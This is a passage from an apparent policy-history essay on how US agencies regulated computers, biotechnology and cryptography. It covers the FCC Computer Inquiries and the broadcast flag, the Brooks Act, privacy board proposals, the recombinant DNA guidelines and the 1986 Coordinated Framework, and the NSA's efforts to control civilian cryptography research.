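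The FCC still claimed authority over the enhanced services it deregulated. It said they fell within its ancillary jurisdiction because they traveled over the interstate network, but it declined to use that jurisdiction except to require AT&T to offer them through a subsidiary. It also preempted inconsistent state rules, reasoning that deregulation could not work if states regulated the same equipment and services. State commissions objected that Congress had reserved part of this field to them. In *Computer and Communications Industry Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the entire scheme.

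Computer services therefore fell into a gap like the Attleboro gap in electricity, except that the FCC created this one on purpose. It relied on competition to protect customers, and it used its jurisdiction mainly to stop states from regulating these services.

### The third inquiry and its partial defeat

Separate subsidiaries were expensive because they duplicated staff and equipment. A telephone company that wanted to offer voicemail, for example, had to do so through a subsidiary instead of storing messages in its own exchange. After the breakup of AT&T in 1984, the regional Bell companies, which had inherited its local telephone networks, bore this expense.

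In 1986 the FCC adopted Computer III, which kept the line between basic and enhanced services but stopped requiring Bell companies to sell enhanced services through a separate company. *The Federal Computer Commission* (2005), an earlier article by Werbach, describes the two steps that replaced this requirement. First, a Bell company had to list every piece of the network its own enhanced service used and offer competitors the same pieces on comparable terms. Later, it was to divide its whole network into building blocks that competitors could buy and combine as they liked, whether or not the Bell company sold a similar service.

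Illinois Bell could sell the service directly to the lumberyards, but it first had to describe the connections it would use and make them available to the Chicago company. Under the building-block plan, the Chicago company could also order a network function that Illinois Bell had never thought of using for lumberyards.

In 1990 the federal appeals court in San Francisco threw out the FCC's 1986 rules because the agency had not shown that bookkeeping requirements could replace separation. The court also rejected the FCC's broad preemption of state rules, relying on the Supreme Court's 1986 decision on state accounting rules. The FCC then adopted stricter accounting and narrower preemption, and the same court upheld those changes in 1994. But it found that the FCC still had not justified ending separation, because the building blocks the agency had accepted were less complete than the ones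 it had promised. The Bell companies continued under interim waivers, and the proceedings were still unfinished in 2005.

The distinction survived, and Congress wrote similar categories into the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, concludes that the FCC certainly contributed to the internet's success. The first internet providers could lease ordinary telephone lines at published prices, and the telephone company could not refuse them for being competitors.

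It is harder to know what would have happened without the FCC's rules. Werbach credits Computer I with preventing AT&T from dominating computing. But AT&T did badly when it was free to sell computers after 1984, and in 1996 it spun off the computer maker NCR, which it had bought five years earlier. This is weak evidence about the 1970s, because by 1984 AT&T had given up the local telephone networks that would have been its main advantage. The FCC's rules probably mattered most by keeping those networks open to everyone else.

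### Computers as radio transmitters

In the Computer Inquiries, the FCC mostly regulated telephone companies. It also regulated computers themselves, because they caused radio interference. A computer's circuits switch on and off thousands or millions of times a second and, unless shielded, emit radio waves at those frequencies. In the late 1970s, people who bought the first home computers found that the machines caused lines and static on nearby television sets.

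The FCC could regulate radio interference from computers without relying on ancillary jurisdiction. In 1968 Congress had authorized it to set rules for devices that could emit enough radio energy to cause harmful interference, and to apply those rules to manufacturers as well as users. In 1979 the FCC set limits for "computing devices," which it defined broadly as digital equipment that used timing signals of more than 10,000 pulses a second. The limits were stricter for machines sold for the home than for those sold to businesses, since a home computer was more likely to be near a neighbor's television. Makers of personal computers had to submit test results and get the FCC's approval before selling their machines.

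Tandy stopped selling its first home computer, the TRS-80 Model I, in the United States in 1981 instead of redesigning it to comply with the FCC's limits. The FCC later relaxed the procedure, and by 2005 many manufacturers could have their machines tested at an accredited laboratory and then declare that they complied. The FCC's logo became common on the backs of computers.

This was an unusually pure form of regulation by technology, since the limits covered both a bank's computer and a child's game machine. It was also very narrow. The FCC could keep a machine off the market for emitting too much radio noise, but the 1979 rules gave it no say over what the machine calculated, how accurately it did so or who used it. The FCC's 1968 authority covered radio emissions, which every computer produced, but nothing else about computers depended on those emissions.

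### The broadcast flag

The FCC's boldest attempt to control the design of computers came out of its regulation of television. Film studios were reluctant to let stations broadcast their programs digitally, because viewers could make perfect copies and send them over the internet. In November 2003 the FCC adopted rules for a *broadcast flag*, a piece of code that a station could send with a program. Any device made after July 1, 2005, that could receive digital television would have to recognize the flag and prevent redistribution of the program.

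The order covered any such device, including a personal computer with a television tuner. Digital rights groups and libraries sued. *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commissions*, the summary of their argument on the Electronic Frontier Foundation's website, warned that the rule would shape the design of video recorders, iPods and cell phones for years.

The FCC had no statute that mentioned copying, and according to the court's opinion, excerpted by FindLaw, it relied only on ancillary jurisdiction. Its lawyers argued that the 1934 act covers the equipment people use to receive communications, including television receivers. In May 2005 the appeals court in Washington struck down the broadcast flag rules in *American Library Association v. FCC*. The opinion begins with the principle, quoted in Jurist's *Broadcast flag ruling [DC Circuit]* (2005), that agencies may regulate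 only under authority Congress has delegated to them. The flag took effect only after the broadcast had arrived, when the viewer tried to send the program somewhere else. The judges found that the device was by then no longer receiving a communication by wire or radio, so the rules failed the first condition of ancillary jurisdiction. Public Knowledge, one of the groups that sued, highlighted the court's remark that the FCC had "never before asserted such sweeping authority."

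An earlier case about the same televisions shows how much a specific statute mattered. In 2002 the FCC required manufacturers to build digital tuners into new sets, over their objection that this would add hundreds of dollars to the price. The FCC cited a 1962 law that let it require televisions to receive every frequency assigned to broadcasting. Congress had passed that law to promote stations on the higher-frequency UHF channels, long before digital television existed. The same appeals court upheld the tuner rule under the 1962 law, whereas the FCC's general mission did not give it enough authority in the later case.

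Werbach thought the flag decision would restrain the FCC less than its opponents hoped. Because the court's reasoning depended on timing, he suggested, the FCC could require a chip that encrypted programs while the set was receiving them, and the studios were already asking Congress to authorize the original rules. The FCC did not require such a chip, Congress did not pass a flag law, and in 2011 the FCC deleted the original rules. Later, according to Courthouse News, judges vacated the FCC's rules on how pay-television companies could encode programs to restrict copying, and warned that ancillary jurisdiction is not "unrestrained authority."

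### Was the FCC a federal computer commission?

In the 1990s politicians warned of a "Federal Computer Commission." Representative Christopher Cox used the phrase in 1998 to attack an FCC program that subsidized internet connections for schools. Werbach argued in a 2005 article that the FCC was already such an agency. It set standards for equipment that people plugged into the telephone network, limited the emissions of every personal computer, and carried out social policies that affected hardware. For example, the 1996 act required a chip for blocking violent programs in television sets with screens of 13 inches or more, and the FCC applied this requirement to computers that could receive broadcasts. Werbach also thinks most of these rules helped the industry.

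His best example of direct control over software is a condition the FCC placed on America Online's purchase of Time Warner in 2001. America Online then had about 61 percent of the instant messaging market and did not let its users exchange messages with people on other services. The FCC had to approve the transfer of Time Warner's cable licenses, and it used that power to forbid the company to offer advanced services such as video over instant messaging until it had connected with competitors. The FCC removed the condition in 2003, after the company showed that its share was falling.

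Still, the label overstates the FCC's role. The FCC's rules applied to computers that plugged into the telephone network, emitted radio energy or received television. If a company used a stand-alone computer in 1985 to decide who got a mortgage, its only contact with the FCC was the FCC label on the machine. Other agencies enforced the banking and civil rights laws that applied if the decisions were unfair. Werbach concedes that computer companies were not subject to the economic duties the FCC imposed on telephone companies and broadcasters, and that most felt its rules only indirectly. His claim that the FCC had regulated every personal computer ever made is also slightly wrong, because companies sold home computers for about two years before the FCC set specific limits.

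The case that the FCC regulated computing is much stronger if regulation includes influence. In 1968 the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on attaching other companies' equipment to its telephone lines, in a case about the Carterfone, a device that connected telephone calls to two-way radios. The FCC then wrote technical standards for attachments, and any manufacturer that met them could sell its device. Personal computer owners could therefore buy a modem from any of these manufacturers and plug it into the wall. The decision helped computing a great deal by limiting what AT&T could refuse. The FCC had this influence mainly because it regulated the telephone network, which computers needed.

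Werbach's main criticism is that the FCC did all this without admitting it and so never developed standards for when it should intervene. The broadcast flag supports his criticism. The FCC believed it had no role in computing, yet it ordered changes to the design of computers under a doctrine that, as it read it, had few limits. Werbach points out that almost anything computers did over a network could undermine some FCC rule. By the logic of *Southwestern Cable*, internet telephone calls threatened telephone regulation, and file sharing threatened digital television. A doctrine suited to protecting broadcasters from cable could have made the FCC a general computer regulator without any vote in Congress. The courts prevented this in 2005 by holding the FCC to the words of the 1934 act.

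### One buyer for the government's computers

Congress once put the federal government's own computers, but no others, under a single authority. By the early 1960s the government was the country's largest computer user. Auditors had found agencies renting machines that would have been cheaper to buy, and renting new ones while others stood idle. The Brooks Act of 1965, named for Representative Jack Brooks of Texas, gave the General Services Administration (GSA), which already managed federal buildings and supplies, authority over buying, leasing and maintaining the computers of nearly all federal agencies.

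Under the act, GSA either bought an agency's computers or delegated the authority to buy them. The National Bureau of Standards advised on technical standards, and the Bureau of the Budget set policy. The act also forbade GSA to interfere with an agency's judgment about what equipment it needed or to control what the agency did with it. Even inside the government, then, Congress separated the power to buy computers from the power to decide their uses.

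The federal government could influence computer manufacturers through its purchases without regulating them. In 1968 President Johnson ordered that computers the government acquired from July 1969 onward be able to use ASCII, a standard code for representing letters and numbers. Manufacturers could still make computers that did not support ASCII, but they could not sell them to the federal government, their largest customer.

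Central purchasing made sense for a few thousand large machines but became a burden when agencies wanted desktop computers by the tens of thousands. GSA delegated more and more purchases back to the agencies. In 1981 Congress exempted military computers used for intelligence, command and weapons. From 1985 losing bidders could challenge a purchase before a GSA board, which added delay. In a 1994 report, Senator William Cohen's staff complained that the process was so slow that agencies often ended up with outdated equipment.

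Congress repealed the Brooks Act in 1996. Each agency now buys its own computers and has a chief information officer responsible for them, under the supervision of the White House budget office. The shift to small computers that ended Grosch's law had also weakened the case for a single buyer. One office could keep track of computing power when it came in a few expensive units, but nobody could sensibly review every desktop computer in Washington.

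### The privacy board

The most ambitious proposal for a computer regulator concerned personal files, the third issue Strassburg had raised in 1966. That year Congress was already arguing over a plan to combine federal statistical records in one national data center. The government dropped the plan after critics warned that the center could become a dossier on every citizen.

In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare considered and rejected an independent agency to regulate every automated system of personal records. The committee thought that such systems were already so widespread that the agency would have to be enormous, and that licensing them would be complicated and costly and might block useful applications. It instead proposed a code of fair practices that people could enforce in court. That same year, Sweden chose to require a license from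 a new Data Inspection Board for computerized files on individuals. The volume of applications led Sweden to simplify the system in the 1980s, which suggests that the American committee's worry about scale was reasonable, although the Swedish board survived.

Senator Sam Ervin, who had just led the Senate's Watergate investigation, was less worried about scale. In May 1974 he introduced a bill to create a Federal Privacy Board with authority over personal information held by federal, state and local governments and by private organizations. Because banks, hospitals, employers, schools and police departments all kept personal files, the board's jurisdiction would have overlapped with that of almost every other regulator in the country.

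Ervin's proposal for a board shrank at each stage. The Senate committee dropped private companies and turned the board into a commission with power mainly to investigate and advise. The House bill had no such body. President Ford opposed a separate commission that could second-guess agencies. The Privacy Act, which he signed on December 31, 1974, set rules for federal agencies' records, left the agencies to apply them with guidance from the budget office, and let individuals sue. Ervin's board was reduced to a seven-member Privacy Protection Study Commission, which had about two years to write a report.

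The study commission's 1977 report recommended separate rules for each kind of record held by private organizations, such as credit, insurance and medical files, because each relationship between a person and an organization raised different problems. It also recommended a permanent independent body to watch over federal agencies and advise the rest of the government. Congress did not create one. It passed laws on the government's access to bank records in 1978, on cable subscribers' records in 1984, and on video rentals in 1988, after a newspaper published a list of films rented by Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee.

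## Biotechnology: a proposed commission and the framework adopted instead, 1974 to today

In July 1974, two months after Senator Ervin introduced his privacy bill, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. The method was only a few years old. Many bacteria carry some of their genes on small rings of DNA called plasmids. A scientist cuts a ring open with an enzyme, adds a gene from another organism, and returns the ring to a bacterium, which copies the new gene each time it divides. A tank of bacteria carrying the human insulin gene can make human insulin.

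Nobody knew whether an added gene might also make a harmless bacterium dangerous, and the bacterium biologists used most, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the worry to 1971, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who heard about the plan, called Berg to object. Berg held off and later led the group that made the 1974 appeal.

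About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975 to decide how to resume the research. On the last evening, lawyers described the lawsuits that might follow an accident, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with the final say over their laboratories. Fredrickson, who soon became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), writes that this strengthened the scientists' resolve to finish the job themselves. The next morning they voted to resume under safeguards, with only four or five opposed. An NIH committee adopted their statement as interim rules the following day.

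### Rules for people who took federal money

The NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976. They required more isolation for experiments that seemed more dangerous, from an ordinary laboratory (P1) to one that let out no untreated air or waste (P4). Scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines prohibited a few experiments and any deliberate release of engineered organisms.

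The NIH pays for research and had no general power to regulate it. Scientists who broke its rules could lose federal money, but companies that took none did not face that penalty. According to Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, other federal agencies soon imposed the same rules on the researchers they funded, and most companies chose to comply although no law required them to.

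Supervision was loose even in laboratories that the NIH guidelines covered. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified to copy the insulin gene. They destroyed the copies and started again, but the NIH learned of the episode only when a journalist called. Some cities acted without waiting for the federal government. In February 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, added its own rules, and set up a committee to visit laboratories.

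### Kennedy's commission

On April 1, 1977, Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the Carter administration's bill, S. 1217. *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* sent universities the text. The bill would have barred anyone from making or possessing recombinant DNA unless they met federal standards, worked in a licensed facility and registered the project. The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) would have issued the licenses, with the power to send inspectors and to exempt activities that posed no significant risk or that another federal law already covered adequately.

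This version had no commission. Kennedy raised the idea in his speech introducing the bill, when he asked whether HEW should have one with a majority of members from outside biomedical research. By July his committee had gone further and rewritten the bill around an independent commission of eleven, six of them non-biologists. English (1978), in *DNA and the Congressional Prerogatives*, sets out its powers:

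- It would control all recombinant DNA experiments, whoever paid for them.
- It had 180 days to write containment rules, with the NIH guidelines as the minimum until then.
- It could inspect laboratories and fine violators up to $10,000 for each breach of the safety rules.
- It could waive its rules where a state or city had equally strict ones and enforced them.

The committee bypassed HEW because the NIH, which was part of HEW, financed much of the research. Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar conflict of interest three years earlier. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that the committee expected the commission and its inspectors to cost about $3.6 million in the first year.

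The commission would have had a narrower field than Ervin's privacy board, because in 1977 only laboratories used the technique. But the April bill covered making or possessing recombinant DNA, so it would have reached every later use as well, including insulin factories and cornfields. It would also have missed some newer methods, because the Senate bill defined recombinant DNA as segments joined outside a cell, and scientists can now change a plant's own genes without adding a joined segment.

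### Why the bills died

Leaders of more than two dozen scientific societies opposed the Senate bill. Their main spokesman, the Brandeis biologist Harlyn Halvorson, objected to a new bureaucracy, the fines, and the influence of lay people on the commission and on the local committees that would approve experiments. Some scientists also feared that the commission would move on to other kinds of genetic research, though Kennedy's staff denied any such intention.

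New evidence helped the bill's opponents. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had helped draft the NIH guidelines and had been among the more worried scientists, wrote to the NIH in April 1977 that putting foreign DNA into the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless except in very special circumstances, a view he admitted he had reached reluctantly. In June, 137 scientists at a conference signed a letter against the bill, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a Reason magazine article hostile to the legislation. Stanley Cohen of Stanford then reported work suggesting that such combinations of DNA already occurred in nature. That fall Kennedy withdrew his support and proposed instead to apply the guidelines to everyone for a year while a commission studied whether permanent legislation was necessary.

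Around the end of 1977, the Carter administration considered regulating recombinant DNA research without a new law. The Public Health Service Act already let the HEW Secretary make rules against the spread of communicable disease, and an engineered germ might count as a source of it. Zimmerman reports in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo he wrote for a House health subcommittee, that this would have worked legally. But many people thought such a broad reading would set a bad precedent, because it might lead to the regulation of many other activities. Officials and congressional staff preferred a short interim law.

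The result was a 1978 House bill, H.R. 11192, which would have extended the guidelines to private laboratories for two years under the HEW Secretary, with fines of up to $5,000. Fredrickson endorsed it as the most promising solution so far. The remaining dispute was over preemption. Universities wanted a single national rule, while environmental groups wanted cities to be able to set stricter ones. The bill would have let a city keep a stricter rule only if the rule was necessary to protect health or the environment. A House committee approved the bill in March, but neither it nor S. 1217 reached the floor.

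Zimmerman blames the failure of the 1977 bills on scientists who misunderstood administrative law and on the many procedural amendments. He worked for the subcommittee that wrote the House bills, so he had some reason to blame others. The more important cause was probably that the feared accident never happened. Congress had passed the first steamboat act three months after the *Moselle* blew up, but without an outbreak, a DNA law seemed less urgent every month. Companies were mostly following the guidelines anyway.

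The NIH also changed its rules much faster than a commission might have. It loosened them in December 1978 and added fourteen members to its advisory committee, six of them from outside biology. By July 1981 it had exempted most work with the standard *E. coli* strain, which about 80 percent of studies used. English, who wanted a strict law, had urged Congress to set a date after which licensed laboratories could not use *E. coli* at all. In 1982 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved human insulin made in *E. coli*, the first drug produced by genetic engineering.

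The gap for private work remained, however. In 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson proposed only that those outside the guidelines notify HEW of their work, and Congress did not act on that either.

### The framework of 1986

The guidelines were of little use once companies wanted to release engineered organisms outdoors. Scientists at Berkeley had removed a gene from a common bacterium that helps frost form on leaves, hoping to protect crops by spraying them with the altered version. The NIH approved a field test in 1983, but opponents sued, and the courts blocked it because the NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company planning a similar test, did not need the NIH's permission. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated the bacteria as a pesticide, and in 1986 it fined the company for testing them on rooftop trees without approval.

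That June, President Reagan approved a policy for the whole field. A statement in the Reagan Library (1986) said that biotechnology would probably become a major industrial force. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) relied on existing statutes and assigned each product to the agency that already regulated its conventional equivalent. If two agencies had jurisdiction over the same product, one would take the lead. Some people now propose the same approach, regulation by use, for AI.

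| Product | Agency | What the law makes subject to control |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin made by bacteria | FDA | Selling a new drug |
| Food from an engineered crop | FDA | Selling unsafe food |
| Engineered crop | Agriculture Department (USDA) | Moving or planting a possible plant pest |
| Insect-killing protein inside a crop | EPA | Selling a pesticide |
| Engineered microbe for industry | EPA | Making a new chemical |

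Some existing laws fit biotechnology awkwardly. To treat a living microbe as a new chemical, the EPA had to decide when a microbe was "new," and it settled mainly on those that combined genes from different genera. Ecologists and microbiologists complained in 1986 that this definition could let harmful organisms through unexamined.

Corn that makes its own insecticide shows how the framework works. A company inserts a gene into corn from *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a soil bacterium whose proteins kill certain caterpillars. Before planting the corn outdoors, the company needs clearance from the USDA. The USDA's authority comes from a law about organisms that damage plants. Corn is not one of these, but companies often insert genes using a disabled form of a bacterium that causes plant tumors, or add a piece of plant virus DNA, and the USDA treats either as grounds for jurisdiction. After field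 trials, the company petitions the USDA to find that the corn is not a plant pest. If the USDA agrees, its oversight ends.

The EPA registers the insecticidal protein as a pesticide and decides how much of it may be in food. It also requires farmers to plant some ordinary corn nearby to slow the development of resistance in insects. The FDA looks at the rest of the kernel, but under its 1992 policy the company consults it voluntarily. If the company had added a gene that let the corn survive a weedkiller, the EPA would review the use of the weedkiller but not the plant. If the corn made a medicine, the FDA would regulate that medicine as a drug.

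The division of labor failed in 2000. The EPA had approved a corn variety called StarLink for animal feed only, because it could not rule out that a protein in it caused allergies. Grain from many farms mixes in the same elevators, and StarLink turned up in taco shells. Companies recalled about 300 products. Federal scientists tested people who had reported reactions and found no sign that the protein had caused them. The EPA stopped approving crops for feed alone.

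### Products that slipped through

In 2011 the lawn-care company Scotts told the USDA that it had made a weedkiller-resistant Kentucky bluegrass without using any plant pest. It had taken the genes from harmless plants and shot the DNA into the grass cells on tiny metal particles. The USDA agreed that it had no jurisdiction, although a wind-pollinated grass is more likely to spread than corn. The same grass would have needed clearance if Scotts had inserted the genes with the usual bacterium, which is a plant pest.

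Animals fit the framework even less well. The FDA regulates engineered animals on the theory that the inserted DNA is a drug because it is intended to affect the structure or function of the animal's body. By that reasoning, a fluorescent aquarium fish that went on sale in 2003 contained a drug, but the FDA chose not to regulate it because people would not eat it. No other federal agency reviewed it, and California barred its sale in the state for more than a decade.

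The FDA did review AquaBounty's salmon, which carries a growth gene from another salmon species and reaches market size much sooner than ordinary farmed salmon. The company first approached the agency in the mid-1990s and got approval in November 2015. Congress then held up imports until 2019 in a dispute over labeling. A federal judge upheld the FDA's authority to regulate the salmon under its drug rules in 2019, but ruled the next year that its environmental review was inadequate. AquaBounty stopped farming fish at the end of 2024. A drug review mainly covers whether the product is safe and effective for the animal, but the salmon's critics were worried about what would happen if it escaped into the ocean.

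The FDA reviewed a British company's engineered mosquitoes until 2017, when it announced that mosquitoes meant to prevent disease were drugs but those meant to reduce the mosquito population were pesticides, which the EPA regulates. The company's mosquitoes were meant to reduce the population, so it had to start again with the same insects at the EPA, which allowed a trial in 2020.

### What approval costs

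The best-known cost figures come from surveys of seed companies, commissioned by the industry group CropLife International. In the 2011 survey, the average cost of bringing a new engineered trait to market was $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory tests and approvals. By 2022 the total had fallen to $115 million, but the regulatory part had risen to about $43 million, and the whole process took more than 16 years. These figures include approvals in several countries, so the American share is smaller, and companies that want lighter rules have some incentive to report high costs. But USDA decisions did become slower, from about six months per crop in the 1990s to about three years by 2011, partly because lawsuits had forced the agency to write longer environmental reviews.

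The safety record is better than the patchwork of regulation would suggest. The National Academies found no sound evidence in 2016 that engineered crops on the market posed more risk to human health than conventional ones. The crops might have been safe without the agencies' reviews, but the finding still weakens the case that a single commission would have done much better on food safety. The case for a commission is stronger for environmental effects such as the spread of weedkiller-resistant plants, which the USDA's plant pest law is poorly suited to regulating.

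### The rule of 2020 and its defeat

The USDA tried for years to move away from the plant pest test. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), it announced a revision in 2004, proposed one in 2008, and adopted a final rule in May 2020. The rule exempted plants with certain changes that a conventional breeder could have made. For most others, regulation depended on whether the plant's new trait could plausibly make it a pest, whatever method the company had used.

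Farm and environmental groups sued in 2021, arguing that the rule effectively abandoned federal oversight. On December 2, 2024, Judge James Donato ruled that the USDA had acted arbitrarily and struck the rule down. *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* (2025), from APHIS, the USDA branch that reviews crops, says that earlier decisions remain valid and that the old procedures restarted between January and March 2025.

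The ruling gave the groups less than they might have wanted, because it brought back the test under which the bluegrass had escaped review. A company can again avoid review by keeping plant pest DNA out of its product. But if a company uses the tumor bacterium, it may now need clearance even for a plant that a breeder could have made, which the 2020 rule would have exempted.

Recent proposals would mostly simplify the framework or coordinate it better. In 2016 the White House proposed an update to clarify which agency does what. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to study competition with China and other matters, recommended simpler routes to market for familiar products and a White House office to coordinate the existing agencies. Members of Congress introduced a bill that month to set up the office, which would not replace the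 agencies as regulators.

The NIH guidelines have always let private laboratories decide whether to follow them, unless another law or a condition of their funding requires it. Cambridge still requires it under the ordinance it adopted in 1977. In May 2025 President Trump restricted federal funding for experiments that could make germs more dangerous. He also asked for a strategy to control such work when it receives no federal money, with proposals for new legislation wherever the government lacked authority.

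## Cryptography: the security agencies' claim to control it, 1975–2000

In 1975, the National Security Agency (NSA) claimed that it alone could pay for research on codes. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic science at universities, asked its lawyers, who found no basis for the claim.

The NSA deciphers foreign governments' messages and protects the American government's own. According to Pierce's *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984), President Truman, not Congress, created the agency in 1952, in a memorandum that was still secret three decades later. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, found no law, policy or regulation that gave the NSA control over private cryptography research. For 25 years the NSA and its allies in government therefore used laws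 written for patents, arms exports and government purchasing to try to control cryptography.

### Codes between strangers

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, usually by courier. That suited armies and embassies, but not a bank with thousands of customers it had never met. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford proposed *public-key cryptography*, in which each person publishes one key and keeps another secret. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical way to do it, now called RSA.

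In a toy version with small numbers, a bank picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. It publishes 33 and a second number, 3. A customer who wants to send the number 4 raises it to the third power, which gives 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The bank raises 31 to the power of its secret number, 7, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

The bank worked out the 7 from its two primes. It subtracted one from each and multiplied the results, 2 × 10 = 20, then found a number that leaves a remainder of one when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can do the same. But in 1977 nobody outside government knew a practical way to split the product of two primes of a hundred digits each.

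The NSA mainly worried that such research might lead foreign governments to adopt codes it couldn't break, and that published work might expose weaknesses in American codes. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, adds that some American code machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War, so a single paper could shorten their useful life.

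Hellman replied that the countries worth spying on already had good codes or soon would. He also thought the United States had the most to lose from weak encryption because it depended most on computers. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said he had seen publications cause losses but could not describe them in public, so outsiders had no way to weigh the two arguments.

### Patents, export rules and grants

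The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 requires the Patent Office to keep an invention secret if the head of a defense agency believes that disclosing it would harm national security. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for a device that enciphered computer data. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed its principles to anyone except federal agents. Davida told a House committee that he first heard of the order by telephone while students in his office listened, and that his department might already have sent copies of his report to people who had asked for it.

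The NSA obtained another order against three Seattle inventors who had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Both orders drew protests, and the government lifted them within months. Inman called the first a bureaucratic error, because Davida's material was already public. He had approved the second himself after his experts disagreed. The scrambler's promoters then used the episode as advertising.

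Secrecy orders were a weak way to control research because they applied only to people who applied for patents. Inman acknowledged that he could not have restricted Davida's work if Davida had published it in a journal.

Export rules seemed to go further. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations required a license to export code machines, anything else on the Munitions List, and technical data about any of these items. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warned the institute that papers at its coming conference might break these rules because foreigners could attend. The conference went ahead, and professors presented some graduate students' papers so that their universities would stand behind them. The government took no action, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer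 had acted on his own.

In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional if they made scientists get permission to disclose their own ideas about cryptography. They thought a narrower review, with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards, might be lawful. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, disagreed, but in a January 1979 speech he called the government's legal resources for controlling private cryptography "sparse." The NSA wanted authority like the Atomic Energy Commission's power over Restricted Data, according to *Science*, but Congress never granted it.

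Research money was another possible means of control. In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal because the NSA wanted to. Adleman said he would not take the NSA's money, partly because he feared losing it if he refused to let the agency classify his results. The White House decided that both agencies would support cryptography. The NSF paid for Adleman's work but required him to report any results that might need classification and to hold them for up to 60 days. MIT objected to these terms for Rivest's grant and negotiated softer ones. Like the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA, the conditions applied only to scientists who took the money.

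### Voluntary review

Inman then tried persuasion. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up a nine-member study group, which included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because members without security clearances could not judge how much secrecy was needed. It proposed instead that authors send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The NSA could ask for changes, and an author who objected could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the result. Davida, the only dissenter, feared that the voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

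By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. Pierce judged in 1984 that the review system had failed, and the NSA itself worried that an author might publish a major breakthrough without submitting it. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports more favorably that the system was still operating, that the NSA had requested few changes, and that research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm.

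Both judgments can be right, since the system took little effort and was mostly harmless, but the NSA could not have stopped a determined author. It also depended on the field being unusually small, with only a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA was still using requests in 2026, when it asked AI companies to limit their work on cryptography.

### Who should protect civilian computers?

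In 1977 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, used its role under the Brooks Act to issue the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher designed at IBM. Banks soon adopted it. IBM's early version had a 128-bit key, but the standard's key had only 56 bits, and each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try. Critics suspected the NSA, which had advised on the design, of making the cipher just weak enough to break.

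The Senate committee found that the NSA had persuaded IBM that the shorter key was sufficient but had not tampered with the design. Cryptographers later learned that some of the NSA's changes had made DES stronger against a method of attack that few people outside government knew about when the cipher was designed. The critics were therefore right about the key but probably wrong about the rest of the cipher.

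In September 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA a much larger civilian role. His directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of government computers, with authority to "review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipments." The directive covered systems holding unclassified information if losing that information could harm national security. The Bureau could issue only computer security standards that a steering group of senior officials had approved. The directive offered private companies advice and help but did not impose requirements on them.

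There was a practical case for this. Congress's auditors had surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable, and the NSA had far more expertise than the Bureau. General William Odom, the NSA's director at the time, argued that giving the Bureau its own program would duplicate work.

Opposition grew after October 1986, when John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued a policy on "sensitive" unclassified information, which he defined to include economic, financial, agricultural and many other kinds of data. Raymond Kammer, the Bureau's deputy director, testified that the definition covered any data anyone would spend money on. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), the president of the company that ran the news database NEXIS feared restrictions on what the company could sell.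 Banks objected separately to the NSA's plan to stop endorsing DES products after 1988. Poindexter's successor withdrew the policy in March 1987, while Congress was considering a bill to reduce the NSA's role.

President Reagan signed that bill in January 1988. The U.S. Congress's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) settled the Bureau's dispute with the NSA by making the Bureau responsible for protecting sensitive unclassified information in most federal computers. The Bureau was to draw on the NSA's guidelines only where it judged them suitable. Section 8 stated that the act did not authorize any agency to control privately owned information.

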